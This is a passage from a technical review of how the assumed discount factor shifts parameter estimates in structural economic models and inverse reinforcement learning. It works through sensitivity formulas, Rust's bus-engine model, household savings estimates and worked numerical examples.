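A small invented example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose we want to know the side θ of a square tile. A catalogue gives the side as c = 2, but we measure the area as 0.5. The gaps are θ − c and θ² − 0.5, and we weight them equally. No value of θ makes both gaps zero. The best fit is θ = 1, which leaves gaps of −1 and 0.5. The entries of G are 1 and 2 and those of D are −1 and 0, so the approximation gives 1/5 as the slope of θ with respect to c. The full formula adds 1 to the denominator because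 the second gap is curved in θ and is not zero. It gives 1/6, which is correct because the exact solution is θ = (c/2)^(1/3). The approximation is therefore a fifth too large. If the catalogue had given the side as 1 and we had measured the area as 1, both gaps would have been zero and 1/5 would have been correct.

Readers of published work often can't tell which situation applies. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) surveyed economic papers that estimate models of this kind and found only three that reported the standard formal test of whether the remaining gaps between model and data are too large to be chance. Informal checks were more common, and 25 papers plotted the model's moments against those in the data.

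### Omitted variables as a special case

Jørgensen illustrates the measure with a linear regression:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + error

Let y be earnings, x₁ years of schooling and x₂ a score on an ability test, with both explanatory variables measured from their averages. The analyst fixes b₂, the effect of ability, and estimates b₁, the effect of schooling. The only moment is the average of (y − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂)x₁, which the estimator sets to zero. G is then minus the average of x₁², D is minus the average of x₁x₂, and

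S = −Σx₁x₂ / Σx₁²

This is the negative of the slope from a regression of ability on schooling. If each extra year of schooling goes with an extra half point on the test, S is −0.5, so raising the assumed effect of ability by 1 lowers the estimated effect of schooling by 0.5. If the two variables are uncorrelated, the choice of b₂ does not affect the estimated effect of schooling.

Leaving ability out of the regression is the same as fixing b₂ at zero. If the true value of b₂ is 2, the estimated effect of schooling is too high by 1, which is −S times 2. Economists call this error omitted-variable bias, and the sensitivity measure gives its exact size. Magnus and Vasnev use the same example.

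Setting γ to zero in inverse reinforcement learning causes a similar error, with the future benefit of an action as the omitted variable.

### Elasticities and quantities built from the estimates

The size of S depends on the units of both parameters, so Jørgensen reports elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the estimate for a 1% change in the fixed parameter, and equals S × c/θ.

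Elasticities need careful interpretation when the fixed parameter is a discount factor. A 1% increase takes γ from 0.95 to 0.9595, which shortens the distance to 1 by about a fifth. An increase of just over 5% takes it to 1, where the models in the previous sections break down. Elasticities are also misleading for estimates near zero. At γ = 0.9, the unskilled learner's reward for practising is −0.062 and its elasticity is about 23, so a 1% increase in γ changes the reward by about 23%, which is only 0.014. For inferred rewards, whose zero point often depends on the normalisation, the plain slope is usually easier to interpret.

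Analysts often care less about the estimates than about something they compute from them, such as the effect of a new tax. Call this quantity h(θ, c). A fixed parameter can affect it directly, and also indirectly by changing the estimates. The chain rule adds the two effects:

H = A + BS

where A is the derivative of h with respect to c with the estimates held constant, and B is the derivative of h with respect to θ.

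In the learner's final session, skill has no further use, so the discount factor has no direct effect on behaviour and A is zero for that session's prediction. At γ = 0.9, raising the assumed γ by 0.01 lowers the predicted chance that an unskilled learner practises in that session by about 0.4 percentage points, entirely through the inferred reward. In an ordinary session, a higher γ directly makes practising more attractive, but it also lowers the inferred rewards, which makes practising less attractive. The two effects cancel exactly, because the rewards inferred at any γ reproduce the observed 80%.

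A reader who disagrees with the values of several fixed parameters can multiply each slope by the change they prefer in that parameter and add up the results. The same method can give a first indication of a richer model's results. The analyst treats the simpler model as the richer one with an extra parameter fixed at zero, and computes the sensitivity to that parameter.

### A test on household savings

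Jørgensen tested the measure on his own version of Gourinchas and Parker's model. In the model, households decide each year how much to consume and how much to save. Their incomes are uncertain, with a 0.3% chance each year of no income at all. Here the discount factor is one of two estimated parameters, and its estimate is 0.944. The other is risk aversion, estimated at 1.860, which determines how strongly households dislike variation in their consumption.

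The moments are the logarithms of average consumption at every age from 26 to 65. Two parameters must fit 40 moments, so some gaps will remain. Jørgensen computed elasticities with both the approximation and the full formula, then re-estimated the model after raising each fixed parameter by 1%. The table gives the results for risk aversion.

| Fixed parameter | Approximation | Full formula | Re-estimation |
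|---|---|---|---|
| Size of permanent income shocks | −0.023 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Size of temporary income shocks | −0.069 | −0.025 | −0.063 |
| Chance of no income | −0.359 | −0.436 | −0.408 |
| Interest rate | −1.365 | −0.687 | −0.945 |
| Typical initial wealth | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.413 |
| Spread of initial wealth | 0.670 | 0.503 | 0.599 |

Of the six fixed parameters, the interest rate has the largest effect on the estimates. A higher rate makes saving more attractive, so households in the model consume less. Greater risk aversion also makes them consume less, so when the analyst assumes a higher interest rate, the estimate of risk aversion has to fall to match the consumption data. The estimated discount factor barely responds to any of the six parameters.

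Jørgensen considers the approximation quite good. It is within about 12% of re-estimation for four of the six parameters, but it overstates the effect of the interest rate by 44% and gets the sign wrong for permanent income shocks, though that effect is tiny. The full formula gets every sign right but understates the effect of the interest rate by 27%.

The two formulas differ because the approximation drops some terms, and for the interest rate, including them halves the answer. The difference between the full formula and re-estimation is harder to explain, since the full formula is meant to give the exact slope. Jørgensen points out that re-estimating after a 1% step does not give a true derivative. Numerical error may also contribute. As he raises the interest rate in equal steps from 1% to 5% above its original value, each step lowers the re-estimated risk aversion by between 0.6% and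 0.9%, but the size of the drop varies irregularly, whereas a smooth relationship would give a more regular pattern.

The largest change tested raises the interest rate by 5%, from 3.44% to 3.61%. For that change, the approximation predicts that risk aversion falls by 6.8% and the full formula predicts 3.4%, while re-estimation gives 4.2%. Jørgensen says that the measure performs very well even for larger changes like this one, and the absolute errors are small, since the approximation predicts a risk aversion of 1.73 and re-estimation gives 1.78. But a reader who preferred an interest rate of 5% would have to extrapolate about nine times as far. The approximation would then put risk aversion at 0.71 and the full formula at 1.28, and Jørgensen's test doesn't show whether either is close.

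Jørgensen chose a model that was practical to re-estimate, so the difference in running time was modest. On a laptop, the approximation took about 0.7 minutes, the full formula took about three minutes longer, and re-estimation took 17 minutes. The terms that the approximation drops are large enough that the full formula seems worth the extra three minutes.

### Why the conclusion about savings barely moves

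Gourinchas and Parker's main conclusion was that households in the model save mostly as a buffer against bad luck before about age 40, and mostly for retirement after that. To separate the two motives, Jørgensen solved the model again without income risk. He counted the saving that remained as retirement saving and the saving that disappeared as buffer saving. He then measured how the difference between the two changes with the interest rate. The table shows the percentage changes when the interest rate rises by 5% of its original value.

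| Quantity | Approximation | Full formula | Re-estimation | Estimates held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | −6.83 | −3.44 | −4.23 | 0 |
| Buffer minus retirement saving, age 30 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −4.97 |
| Buffer minus retirement saving, age 60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.64 | −2.53 |

Risk aversion falls by about 4%, but the balance between the motives changes by less than 1% at either age. Jørgensen attributes this to the estimator having to match consumption at every age. Since income is given, matching consumption largely determines saving too. When the interest rate changes, the estimated parameters adjust to keep saving close to the data.

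The last column shows what happens if the analyst changes the interest rate but keeps the old estimates. Researchers sometimes do this as a quick check, but it counts only the direct effect, A, and so exaggerates the change fourfold at age 60 and by a factor of about 200 at age 30. The planner in the previous section made the same mistake when it used rewards inferred at one γ to plan with another.

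The approximation is much more accurate for the savings motives than for risk aversion, although it uses the same slopes for both, probably because its errors in the two estimated parameters offset each other in their effect on consumption. A sensitivity measure can therefore be accurate for one result from a model and poor for another. The stability of the savings motives also depends on how close they are to the data. The data don't constrain risk aversion as directly, and an inferred reward is more like risk aversion, since the analyst observes the behaviour but never the reward.

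Jørgensen also applies the approximation to a model that was too slow to re-estimate. Florian Oswald's 2019 model of home ownership and migration in the United States has 19 estimated parameters, 38 moments and eight fixed parameters, including a discount factor of 0.96. Oswald used it to calculate how much people value the option of moving to another region. According to the approximation, a 1% increase in the discount factor lowers that value by 0.13%, while a 1% increase in the assumed risk aversion raises it by 1.35%. Some of the underlying estimates are far more sensitive. One of the two parameters for the extra satisfaction of owning a home has an elasticity of −86 with respect to the discount factor, partly because the estimate is close to zero (−0.009). Jørgensen has no re-estimated results to compare with the approximation for this model, which has twice as many moments as estimated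 parameters.

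## How well does the measure work in models of choice over time?

Checking the slopes against re-estimation requires a model of choice over time small enough to estimate repeatedly. Lau uses the bus-engine model from Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). The slopes give poor estimates for large changes in the discount factor. Extending the slope at γ = 0.9999 in a straight line to γ = 0.85 gives an engine replacement cost of −0.11, while re-estimation gives 7.98.

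The slope itself need not be wrong for this to happen. To see why, it helps to know how Lau computes it.

### Treating the values as unknowns

Jørgensen's formula describes an estimator that searches only over θ. In a dynamic model, the predictions also depend on the state values V, which change with both θ and γ. Rust handled this by solving the Bellman equation again for every θ that the search tried. Each solution took about a minute on Rust's IBM PC.

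Lau starts from a different formulation, in which V is a further set of unknowns and the Bellman equation is a constraint. The estimator chooses θ and V together to

maximise ℓ(θ, V; γ) subject to F(θ, V; γ) = 0

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed choices. F is V minus the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one entry per state. The documentation of econirl, a software package for these models, likewise writes the choice probabilities as a function of θ and a separate list of values. The answer is the same as Rust's because only one V satisfies the constraint at any given θ. The difference is that the search may violate the Bellman equation along the way, as long as it holds at the end.

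The discount factor now appears in two places, the choice probabilities and the constraint, and the sensitivity has to account for both. Lau attaches a multiplier λ to each state's Bellman equation and works with the combined function M = ℓ + λ′F. At the solution, the derivatives of M with respect to θ and V are zero, and so is F. All three conditions must still hold after a small change in γ. Differentiating them gives

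M_θθ S_θ + M_θV S_V + F_θ′ S_λ = −M_θγ

M_Vθ S_θ + M_VV S_V + F_V′ S_λ = −M_Vγ

F_θ S_θ + F_V S_V = −F_γ

Subscripts on M and F denote derivatives. The unknowns S_θ, S_V and S_λ are the slopes of the estimates, values and multipliers with respect to γ. The equations are linear in these unknowns, however complicated the model is. A bus model with two cost parameters and 90 mileage states has 182 equations, which a computer solves almost instantly. If the model has no constraint, only the first equation remains, without its V and λ terms, and solving it gives Jørgensen's measure.

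Lau assumes that the functions are smooth and that the problem has a unique solution in the interior of the allowed range. If the solution weren't unique, a small change in γ could make the estimate jump from one maximum to another, and no slope would describe the jump. A solution on the boundary can also be a problem. If the analyst requires a cost to be at least zero and the estimate is exactly zero, the estimate may rise when γ moves one way and stay at zero when γ moves the other way, so no single slope would describe both responses.

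The equations also need to have a unique solution. The constraint causes no difficulty, because F_V equals I − γP, where P contains the transition probabilities under the fitted policy, and I − γP always has an inverse when γ is below 1. But if the log-likelihood is nearly flat in some direction of θ, the slopes can be very large, because the data do little to determine the estimates in that direction.

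Predictions about a changed environment need one more step. The new environment has its own Bellman equation, which the analyst also has to differentiate.

### A check by hand

The example of the learner from the earlier sections is simple enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose an observer assumes that practising has a reward of zero for an unskilled learner and θ for a skilled one, and so has to estimate only θ. In the record, the learner practised in 40 of 50 unskilled sessions (80%) and 960 of 1,000 skilled sessions (96%), the same percentages as before.

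Only the gap D between the values of the two states affects the learner's choices, so the Bellman equation reduces to

D = log(1 + exp(θ + γD)) − log(1 + exp(γD))

At γ = 0.861, the model reproduces both percentages exactly, with θ = ln 6 (1.792) and D = ln 5. This is the breakdown point found earlier, where the inferred reward of practising while unskilled is zero, so the observer's assumption happens to fit. The three linear equations are

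−38.4 S_θ − 33.1 S_D − 0.96 S_λ = 61.8

−33.1 S_θ − 34.4 S_D + 0.862 S_λ = 64.3

−0.96 S_θ + 0.862 S_D = 0.258

and their solution is S_θ = −1.00, S_D = −0.81 and S_λ = 3.70. Raising the assumed γ by 0.01 should therefore lower the estimate of θ by about 0.01. The table compares this straight line with re-estimation.

| Assumed γ | θ from the slope at 0.861 | θ from re-estimation | Fitted chance of practising, unskilled |
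|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.653 | 3.178 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.153 | 2.235 | 73% |
| 0.861 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 1.703 | 1.707 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 1.663 | 1.671 | 82% |

The slope is accurate to within 0.01 for γ of 0.861 and above. It is off by 0.08 at γ = 0.5 and by 0.52 at γ = 0.

The last column shows that the fit now gets worse as γ moves away from 0.861, which could not happen when the reward was free to take any value in each state. At γ = 0, the log-likelihood is 9.6 below that of the best fit, which is strong evidence that the learner doesn't ignore the future. At γ = 0.95, it is only about 0.02 below, so we can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.861 using this record. All of this evidence comes from the assumption that practice gives an unskilled learner no immediate reward, and without that assumption every γ fits perfectly again.

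### Harold Zurcher's engines

Rust's model has the same features on a larger scale. Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The two unknowns are the replacement cost and a maintenance cost proportional to mileage.

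Rust estimated the two costs at two discount factors, 0.9999 and 0. With monthly steps, 0.9999 corresponds to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year. The table gives the estimates in units of the noise, with standard errors in brackets.

| Buses | Assumed γ | Replacement cost | Monthly maintenance cost per 5,000 miles | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer (groups 1–3) | 0.9999 | 11.73 (2.60) | 0.0048 (0.0018) | −2,708.4 |
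| Newer (groups 1–3) | 0 | 8.30 (1.04) | 0.1099 (0.0262) | −2,710.7 |
| Older (group 4) | 0.9999 | 10.08 (1.58) | 0.0023 (0.0006) | −3,304.2 |
| Older (group 4) | 0 | 7.64 (0.72) | 0.0715 (0.0138) | −3,306.0 |
| All four groups | 0.9999 | 9.76 (1.23) | 0.0026 (0.0006) | −6,055.3 |
| All four groups | 0 | 7.31 (0.51) | 0.0703 (0.0108) | −6,061.6 |

Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the older buses' records from the raw data and got the same two cost estimates with a discount factor of 0.9999, although ten of the monthly mileage changes differed.

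For all four groups together, setting γ to zero lowers the estimated replacement cost by a quarter and multiplies the estimated maintenance cost by 27. A manager who ignores the future would replace an engine only if this month's maintenance bill were high enough to justify it, so with γ at zero, only a steep maintenance cost can explain why Zurcher replaced engines.

Rust converted the estimates to dollars using the average cost of replacing an engine on the newer buses, $9,499. At γ = 0.9999, the monthly maintenance cost rises by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus that has run 300,000 miles costs $225 a month more to maintain than one with a new engine. The same conversion at γ = 0 gives about $126 for every 5,000 miles, or roughly $7,500 a month more for the high-mileage bus. Rust considered such a steep rise implausible and took it as a reason to believe that Zurcher's discount factor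 was large.

Rust also showed Zurcher several curves of the monthly chance of replacement at different mileages, and Zurcher picked those that level off at 7 or 8% beyond 350,000 miles. The γ = 0 model predicts more than 20% at 450,000 miles. Zurcher said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage.

The choices alone provide much less evidence about γ. With a linear maintenance cost and all four groups, the log-likelihood of the replacement decisions is 6.4 higher at γ = 0.9999 than at γ = 0. The advantage shrinks to 1.4 if the cost can follow a quadratic curve. With a cubic curve, γ = 0 fits better by 0.1, and when the cost can take any value at each mileage, the two fit equally well. Rust pointed out that the data reject γ = 0 only under the analyst's assumptions about maintenance costs. Similarly, the learner's record ruled out γ = 0 only under an assumption about the reward.

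### The slopes against re-estimation

Lau's estimates at γ = 0.9999 are close to Rust's figures for the older buses. The table uses the slopes given earlier, 69 at γ = 0.9999 and 2.3 at γ = 0.85, to show what an analyst using either discount factor would predict for the other.

| Assumed γ | Replacement cost, re-estimated | Replacement cost, predicted from the slope at the other end |
|---|---|---|
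| 0.85 | 7.98 | −0.11 |
| 0.9999 | 10.21 | 8.3 |

Both predictions are poor. A negative replacement cost would mean that Zurcher valued replacing engines for its own sake, regardless of mileage. The analyst who starts from 0.85 gets the direction right but predicts only about 15% of the true increase.

The straight line from γ = 0.9999 becomes inaccurate well before 0.85. Re-estimation at 0.85 gives a replacement cost of 7.98, but the line already falls to that value at γ = 0.967 and gives lower costs at every smaller γ. The re-estimated cost has an average slope of about 15 over the whole interval, less than a quarter of the slope at the upper end, so the steep part of the curve lies close to 1.

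Whether this matters depends on which discount factors the reader considers possible. A monthly γ of 0.85 values a cost one year away at 14% of its face value, which would be extraordinary for a bus company. Annual interest rates of 1% and 10% correspond to monthly discount factors of about 0.9992 and 0.9921. Extrapolating from the slope at 0.9999 lowers the replacement cost by 0.05 at 0.9992 and by 0.54 at 0.9921. Both changes are small next to the standard error of 1.58 that Rust reports for the older buses. The local measure is therefore useful to a reader who believes that Zurcher discounted at something like a market rate, because it shows that γ hardly affects the replacement cost. A reader who thinks he might have been much less patient would need to see the model re-estimated.

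Rust's own trials only partly fit this. He reported that changing γ from 0.9999 to 0.999999 or to 0.98 made a negligible difference to the estimates. Lau's slope implies a change of about 0.007 for the move to 0.999999, which is negligible, but a fall of 1.4 for the move to 0.98. If the slope increases steadily with γ, the true fall would be between 0.3 and 1.4, because the curve would lie above the straight line with Lau's slope and below the line joining the two re-estimated values. Rust may have meant that the change was negligible compared with the standard error, but the upper part of that range is hard to reconcile with his description.

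Changing the scale on which γ is measured does not seem to make the predictions reliable. An increase of 0.01 in γ means little at 0.85 but is impossible at 0.9999, so the analyst could instead measure changes by the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ), which stretches out the region near 1. Starting from 0.85, this predicts a cost of 10.5 at the upper end, close to the re-estimated 10.21. But starting from 0.9999, it predicts 10.16 at the lower end, where the re-estimated cost is 7.98, so the good result from 0.85 looks like luck.

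A more reliable approach is to follow the curve of estimates as γ changes. *Structural Estimation Using Parametric Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2019) starts with the same kind of constrained problem and traces the solution continuously as a parameter changes. Methods of this type generally take a short step along the slope, correct the result so that the first-order conditions hold again, and repeat. This takes more computation than finding a single slope, but it gives the estimates and their confidence intervals at every γ along the way.

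For the bus engines, the tracing gave a best-fitting γ significantly larger than 1, which would mean that Zurcher gave later costs more weight than present ones. The total value of a state is infinite at γ = 1, but choices depend only on differences between values, which can stay finite. When Rust had earlier tried to estimate γ, the search tended to push it towards 1. He suggested that Zurcher might have been minimising his long-run average cost, which a discounted model can imitate only as γ approaches 1. Rust could not estimate γ precisely, whereas the later paper calls it well identified. The finding depends on the assumed shape of the maintenance cost and should not be taken as a measurement of Zurcher's patience.

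Most applied work still relies on re-estimating the model at a few values of γ. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026), for example, models replacement decisions that may depend on what happens at neighbouring sites. It assumes a monthly γ of 0.90 and re-estimates at 0.85 and 0.95. The parameter for the influence of neighbours changes by less than 1% across that range, from −0.4306 to −0.4343, while the parameters for a site's own condition shift systematically. The paper concludes that its main finding about coordination between sites is robust.

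That conclusion seems right for the range tested, but the range is strange. Even 0.95 is very low for monthly steps. Market rates would put γ above 0.99, and no trial used a value near that. The log-likelihood also falls by 50 between 0.85 and 0.90 and by a further 75 between 0.90 and 0.95. Drops that large suggest that the model fits best with very impatient decision makers, or that something else in it is wrong and a low γ is compensating for it.

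### Choices that end the search

Lau's other application is a dynamic matching model, in which people decide over time whether to form a match and with whom. Researchers use such models to infer the gain from a match by comparing how often people accept one with how often they wait. Accepting a match takes a person out of the market, and the value of staying depends heavily on γ.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect on one side of the market. Suppose a single person forms a match in 10% of years. Matches are permanent, and the anchor action is to stay single, with a reward of zero. A single person's value is then −ln 0.9/(1 − γ), which is the value of being free to choose, repeated every year. The lifetime value of a match has to explain the observed odds of 1 to 9 and also make up for giving up that freedom:

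W = ln(1/9) − γ ln 0.9/(1 − γ)

| Assumed γ | Value of staying in the market | Inferred lifetime value of a match | Inferred value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | −1.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | −0.20 | −0.010 |
| 0.99 | 10.43 | 8.23 | 0.082 |

The inferred value changes sign at γ = 0.954. An analyst who assumes 0.95 concludes that matches are slightly worse than staying single, and one who assumes 0.96 concludes the opposite.

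The local measure predicts the lifetime value badly. Its slope at γ = 0.95 is 42, which predicts a value of 1.49 at γ = 0.99, but the correct value is 8.23. The analyst could instead report the constant yearly payoff that would add up to the same lifetime value, which is (1 − γ)W = ln(1/9) + γ ln 10. This is linear in γ, so the local measure predicts it exactly at any distance from γ = 0.95. The two quantities contain the same information and change sign at the same γ. An analyst who can choose how to express the target parameter should therefore try to avoid sums over an agent's whole future, because their size depends on γ for reasons that have little to do with preferences.

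### Bounds that need no slope

A slope can't support a claim about a wide range of discount factors without some knowledge of the curve's shape. In the global analysis, Lau looks for cases where the inferred reward only rises or only falls as γ increases. In those cases, the rewards calculated at the two ends of the range bound all the rewards in between.

For actions that reset the state, such as replacing an engine, Lau's result from earlier gives the direction at once, provided that the reward can take any value in each state. The power series for the inferred reward suggests a condition for other cases. Suppose we can rank the states so that three things are true:

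- The agent chooses the anchor action less often in higher states.
- Action a makes higher states more likely next period than the anchor does.
- Under the anchor action, starting from a higher state makes higher states more likely next period.

Every term dₖ is then zero or positive, so the inferred reward of a never rises with γ. If action a instead makes lower states more likely, its inferred reward never falls with γ. All three conditions concern observed choices and transitions, so the analyst can check them before choosing a discount factor. The conditions do not hold in Abbring and Daljord's three-state example, where the difference between two inferred rewards changes sign twice.

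The condition holds for the learner. If the observer assumes only that γ lies between 0.9 and 0.99, the inferred reward of practising while unskilled lies between −0.207 and −0.062. The reward is negative throughout that range, so the observer can conclude that the learner dislikes practising while unskilled without choosing a single γ. If the range starts at 0.8, the upper bound on the reward rises to 0.099 and its sign is no longer certain.

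The observer can also look for the breakdown point directly. Lau finds it by bisection, which means repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The learner's reward is positive at 0.8 and negative at 0.9, so the breakdown point lies between them. At the midpoint, 0.85, the reward is 0.018, so the point is above 0.85. At 0.875 the reward is −0.022, so the point is below 0.875. Ten halvings narrow the interval from 0.1 to about 0.0001. If the reward moves in only one direction, there is only one such point. Otherwise, bisection finds one crossing but doesn't show whether there are others.

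A breakdown point is often more useful to readers than a slope. They can compare a statement such as "the learner dislikes practising if γ is above 0.861" with their own beliefs about γ, and the statement remains correct far from the value the analyst assumed.

### When the end points mislead

Predictions can go up and down as γ changes even when every inferred reward moves in one direction. The direct effect of γ on the agent's planning may oppose its indirect effect through the inferred rewards.

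Return to the learner's final session, when skill has no further use, and suppose the school now offers a prize for practising in it. The prize is worth 2 and arrives two sessions later. The log-odds that an unskilled learner practises are then

ln 4 − γ ln 5 + 2γ²

The first two terms are the inferred reward, which falls steadily as the assumed γ rises. The last term is the discounted prize, which rises slowly at first and then faster. The predicted chance of practising is 80% at γ = 0, 74% at γ = 0.4, 80% again at γ = 0.8 and 85% at γ = 0.99. An analyst who tried only 0 and 0.8 would report that the prediction doesn't depend on the discount factor.

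Rust used his model to compute how many engines Zurcher would replace each year at different engine prices, with the estimates for γ = 0.9999 and for γ = 0. At the actual price of $4,343 for parts, the two predictions are the same because both models fit behaviour at that price. Predicted replacements change much more with price under γ = 0, so they are higher than under γ = 0.9999 when engines are cheaper and lower when engines are more expensive. Past prices had hardly varied, so Rust could not tell from the records which predictions were right.

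When the direction of γ's effect is not known, Lau finds the bounds by optimisation. The analyst specifies a range for γ and solves for the smallest and largest values of the target parameter that are consistent with the model's equations for some γ in that range. In the prize example, with γ between 0 and 0.8, the bounds are 74% and 80%. The minimum occurs at γ = 0.402, so checking only the end points of the range would miss it.

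*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on predictions in a similar way, but also drops the assumption that the analyst knows the anchor action's reward. It shows that the possible answers for a single number, such as average welfare, form an unbroken interval under mild conditions, so two optimisations, one for each end, are enough to find the whole range. The main results take the discount factor as known, and an extension covers the case where it is not.

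If the optimiser used to find these bounds stops at a local minimum, the reported interval is too narrow and the conclusion looks more robust than it is. When γ is the only uncertain parameter and the rewards have a closed form, a simpler safeguard is to compute the target at a few hundred values of γ and plot the curve. This would take too long for a model that takes days to estimate, so the bounds have to come from the optimiser.

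## How would the measure be computed for an inverse reinforcement learning method?

Kang's proof that entropy-based IRL and dynamic discrete choice are the same model suggests that Lau's slopes should work for reward weights as well as for engine costs. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, report that the learnt reward varies with the discount factor, γ, and complain that existing algorithms overlook the need to estimate γ. But no published IRL study appears to compute the slope of an inferred reward with respect to γ. The method below is therefore built from published formulas and still needs to be tested on a real IRL problem.

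The most similar calculation is in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same kind of formula inside an IRL algorithm. The algorithm differentiates the solution of an inner problem with respect to the reward parameters to improve those parameters. The sensitivity measure instead treats the reward weights as the solution and differentiates them with respect to γ.

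*Deep PQR* (2020), which presents an IRL method based on anchor actions, tests the assumed discount factor on three simulated datasets. Their true discount factors were 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and the method was fitted to all three assuming 0.9. Its reward estimates improved as the true value approached 0.9. A maximum-entropy method that in effect assumes γ = 0 gave very accurate estimates when the true value was 0 and very large errors when it was 0.9. This check requires knowing the true reward, so it only works in simulation. With real records, an analyst can compute a slope that shows how much the estimate moves as the assumed discount factor changes, but not how far the estimate is from the true reward.

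### Matching the parts

Van der Laan and colleagues describe the standard IRL estimator in a form that fits Lau's method directly.

| Part of the sensitivity calculation | Counterpart in IRL |
|---|---|
| Target parameter | Reward weights θ, one for each feature of a state or action |
| Criterion to maximise | Log-likelihood L of the observed actions |
| Constraint | Soft Bellman equation |
| Fixed parameter | Discount factor γ |

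The soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each θ and γ. We can therefore substitute that solution into the likelihood, which leaves L as a function of θ and γ alone. At the best-fitting weights, the derivative of L with respect to θ is zero:

L_θ(θ; γ) = 0

Differentiating this condition with respect to γ, as in Jørgensen's derivation, gives

L_θθ S + L_θγ = 0

S = −(L_θθ)⁻¹ L_θγ

L_θθ is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. L_θγ is the change in the gradient L_θ when γ changes and the weights are held fixed. Changing γ shifts the peak of the likelihood, so the best-fitting weights change too. Lau shows that the short formula gives the same slope as the larger linear system that treats the state values as unknowns.

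The computation has six steps:

1. Estimate θ at the assumed γ, and run the search until L_θ is very close to zero.
2. Compute L_θθ. Software that reports standard errors has often done this already.
3. Keep θ fixed and set γ slightly above and slightly below the assumed value. Solve the soft Bellman equation at each, compute L_θ, and divide the difference by the gap in γ. This gives L_θγ.
4. Solve the linear equations L_θθ S = −L_θγ.
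5. If the target is something built from the weights, apply the chain rule.
6. Estimate the weights again at one other γ, and compare the result with the straight line.

The easiest mistake is to change γ in step 3 without solving for the state values again. For the machine in the earlier sections, keeping the old values would give a slope of 0.36 for the repair cost at γ = 0.9, instead of the correct 0.66.

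The solutions also have to be precise. Rawat and Rust show that a small error in satisfying the Bellman equation can produce an error up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large in the values. An error that is the same in every state doesn't matter, because choices depend only on differences between values, but other errors can obscure the small change that step 3 is meant to measure.

An analyst can avoid the small steps in γ by differentiating the soft Bellman equation directly. With θ fixed,

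dV/dγ = (I − γP)⁻¹PV

where P contains the transition probabilities under the fitted policy. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) differentiates the same equation for a different purpose, learning a model of the environment. It is still worth checking exact derivatives against numerical ones. In Lau's worked example for the bus engines, the printed derivative that corresponds to L_θγ has an extra factor of γ. This hardly matters at 0.9999, but it would matter at 0.85.

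### A learner with one reward weight

Suppose, as before, that practising leads to the skilled state and resting leads to the unskilled one, but the learner's only reward is now θ for each session spent skilled. The observer sees the learner practise 90% of the time in both states.

The next state depends only on the action, so being skilled now is worth exactly θ more than being unskilled. Practising brings that advantage one session later, and the log-odds of practising are therefore γθ. The observed odds are 9 to 1, which gives

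θ = ln 9/γ

or 2.441 at γ = 0.9.

To get the slope from the general formula, suppose the record has 100 sessions and the learner practised in 90 of them. The log-likelihood is

L = 90γθ − 100 log(1 + exp(γθ))

At the estimate, L_θθ is −9γ², or −7.29, and L_θγ is −9γθ, or −19.78. The slope S is therefore −θ/γ, or −19.78/7.29 = −2.71, and the elasticity is exactly −1.

| Assumed γ | θ from the slope at 0.9 | θ from re-estimation |
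|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 4.39 |
| 0.8 | 2.713 | 2.747 |
| 0.9 | 2.441 | 2.441 |
| 0.95 | 2.306 | 2.313 |
| 0.99 | 2.197 | 2.219 |

The straight line is accurate to about 1% for γ from 0.8 to 0.99, but at γ = 0.5 it gives a weight 20% too small. The elasticity is more accurate here because θ is proportional to 1/γ, so a straight line relating log θ to log γ is exact however far γ changes.

With 100 sessions, the standard error of θ is 0.37. Moving the assumed γ from 0.9 to 0.95 changes the estimate by 0.13, so an observer could reasonably worry more about sampling error. With 10,000 sessions, the standard error falls to 0.037 but the slope does not shrink, so the same change in γ moves the estimate by about 3.5 standard errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for a related setting with a fixed number of steps that the squared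 error in the weights falls in proportion to the number of recorded trajectories. But the error in their theorem is measured from the weights that fit best under the assumed model. More data would bring our observer closer to (ln 9)/γ for whatever γ they had assumed.

### When the discount factor also weights the record

The likelihood above counts every session equally. Many IRL methods do not. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the gradient in causal-entropy IRL is the gap between two totals:

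L_θ = (discounted feature total in the data) − (discounted feature total under the model)

Both totals weight step t by γᵗ. For linear rewards, a discounted likelihood, which multiplies the log-probability of the action at step t by γᵗ, has the same gradient. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out this likelihood and notes that it also allows non-linear rewards.

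Changing γ therefore changes both totals. Write F_D(γ) for the data's total and F_M(θ, γ) for the model's. The estimate makes them equal, and differentiating that equality gives

S = (∂F_M/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂F_D/∂γ − ∂F_M/∂γ)

Leaving out the data term can make the slope badly wrong. Suppose the learner starts unskilled and then practises at a steady rate of 90% in a very long record. The discounted number of skilled sessions is 0.9γ/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 at γ = 0.9 and 9.1 at γ = 0.91. The data's total and the model's total both grow with γ in this way, so most of the change cancels and the slope is still −2.71. An analyst who computed the data's total once and varied γ only in the model would get a slope of −126.

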